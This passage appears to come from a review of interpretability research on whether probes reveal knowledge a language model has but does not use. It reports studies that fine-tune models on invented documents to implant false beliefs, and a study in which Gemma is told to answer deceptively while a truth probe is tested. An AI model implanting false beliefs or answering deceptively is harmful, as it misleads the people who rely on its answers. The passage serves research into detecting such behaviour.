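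The fine-tuning was light, however, and may have left most of the pretrained network's knowledge untouched. Training all the parameters instead of a small added set lowered the recovered share from 76% to 69%. The models also had to give the right answers for Alice, so training favored keeping them. Joshi and colleagues' small networks likewise had to give true answers for some authors.

A prompt can have a similar effect without any fine-tuning. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), adding a series of wrongly answered questions to the prompt reduced the UnifiedQA model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of a method that reads the model's activations without using labelled answers stayed about the same, at 82.1% before and 83.8% after.

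### False facts that look true inside

When training gives a model no reason to keep the right answer, a probe may not find it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents that treated a false claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One such claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The model then usually applied the false claim in related tasks and defended it when challenged. Its activations for the claim often resembled those for things it had learned in pretraining. Blatant falsehoods, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, could still be distinguished from what it had learned in pretraining, as could false claims that appeared only in the prompt.

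A probe trained to recognise true statements could therefore accept an inherited error as true. The cake example is especially strong evidence of this, because the pretraining text must have contained the right temperature many times. Even if no probe finds the right answer, the network may have been large enough to learn it.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) found the same pattern with the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words the activations in a middle layer would push the model to produce. When the prompt contained a false fact, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared often in the lens output for the original Qwen3-8B. In models fine-tuned on documents about one false fact, these words still appeared for other falsehoods but not for the one in the documents. The fine-tuning had therefore not simply damaged the models' ability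 to recognise false statements. Counting these words detects signs of disbelief but does not search for the correct fact, which could still be somewhere in the network.

### Information that the model does not use

A probe can find information that the model does not use to produce its answer. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained networks on language tasks that did or did not require a property such as verb tense. Probes could detect the property about equally well in both cases.

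*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined cases where a model chose the wrong value from about 50 candidates. A probe on the final layer identified the right value 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. The network had kept the value but may have been unable to select it. A larger network might have learned to do so. In that case, the error would still be capacity-limited, but at a later step than storage.

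Experimenters test whether a model uses some information by removing or changing it and seeing whether the answer changes, as Studdiford and Lupyan did when they switched off attention heads. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied this test to a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to answer factual questions deceptively, split its activations into 16,384 features, and ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe and, separately, by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 2 features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

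Removing features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13–27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Much of what the probe relied on therefore had little influence on the answer. Removing the shared features also did not make the model more truthful. In one test, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, so the intervention mostly shifted the margin toward "False".

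The method used to find a probe's direction also affects how much that direction influences the model's output. Mallen and colleagues reversed the activations along each probe's direction and measured the change in the output. Directions found by subtracting the average activations for false statements from those for true ones had a much larger effect than directions found by fitting weights. But the effect was small in the middle layers, where probes had been best at finding the right answer in prompts with Bob.

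The strongest evidence that a network could have answered correctly is an intervention that makes it do so. Adding a skill direction improved the moves of Karvonen's chess model, and a new threshold corrected most of the small Qwen model's mistakes on invalid conclusions. Such interventions can also fail for reasons unrelated to capacity, for example if the experimenter picks the wrong layer or direction, so a failed intervention is much weaker evidence than a successful one.
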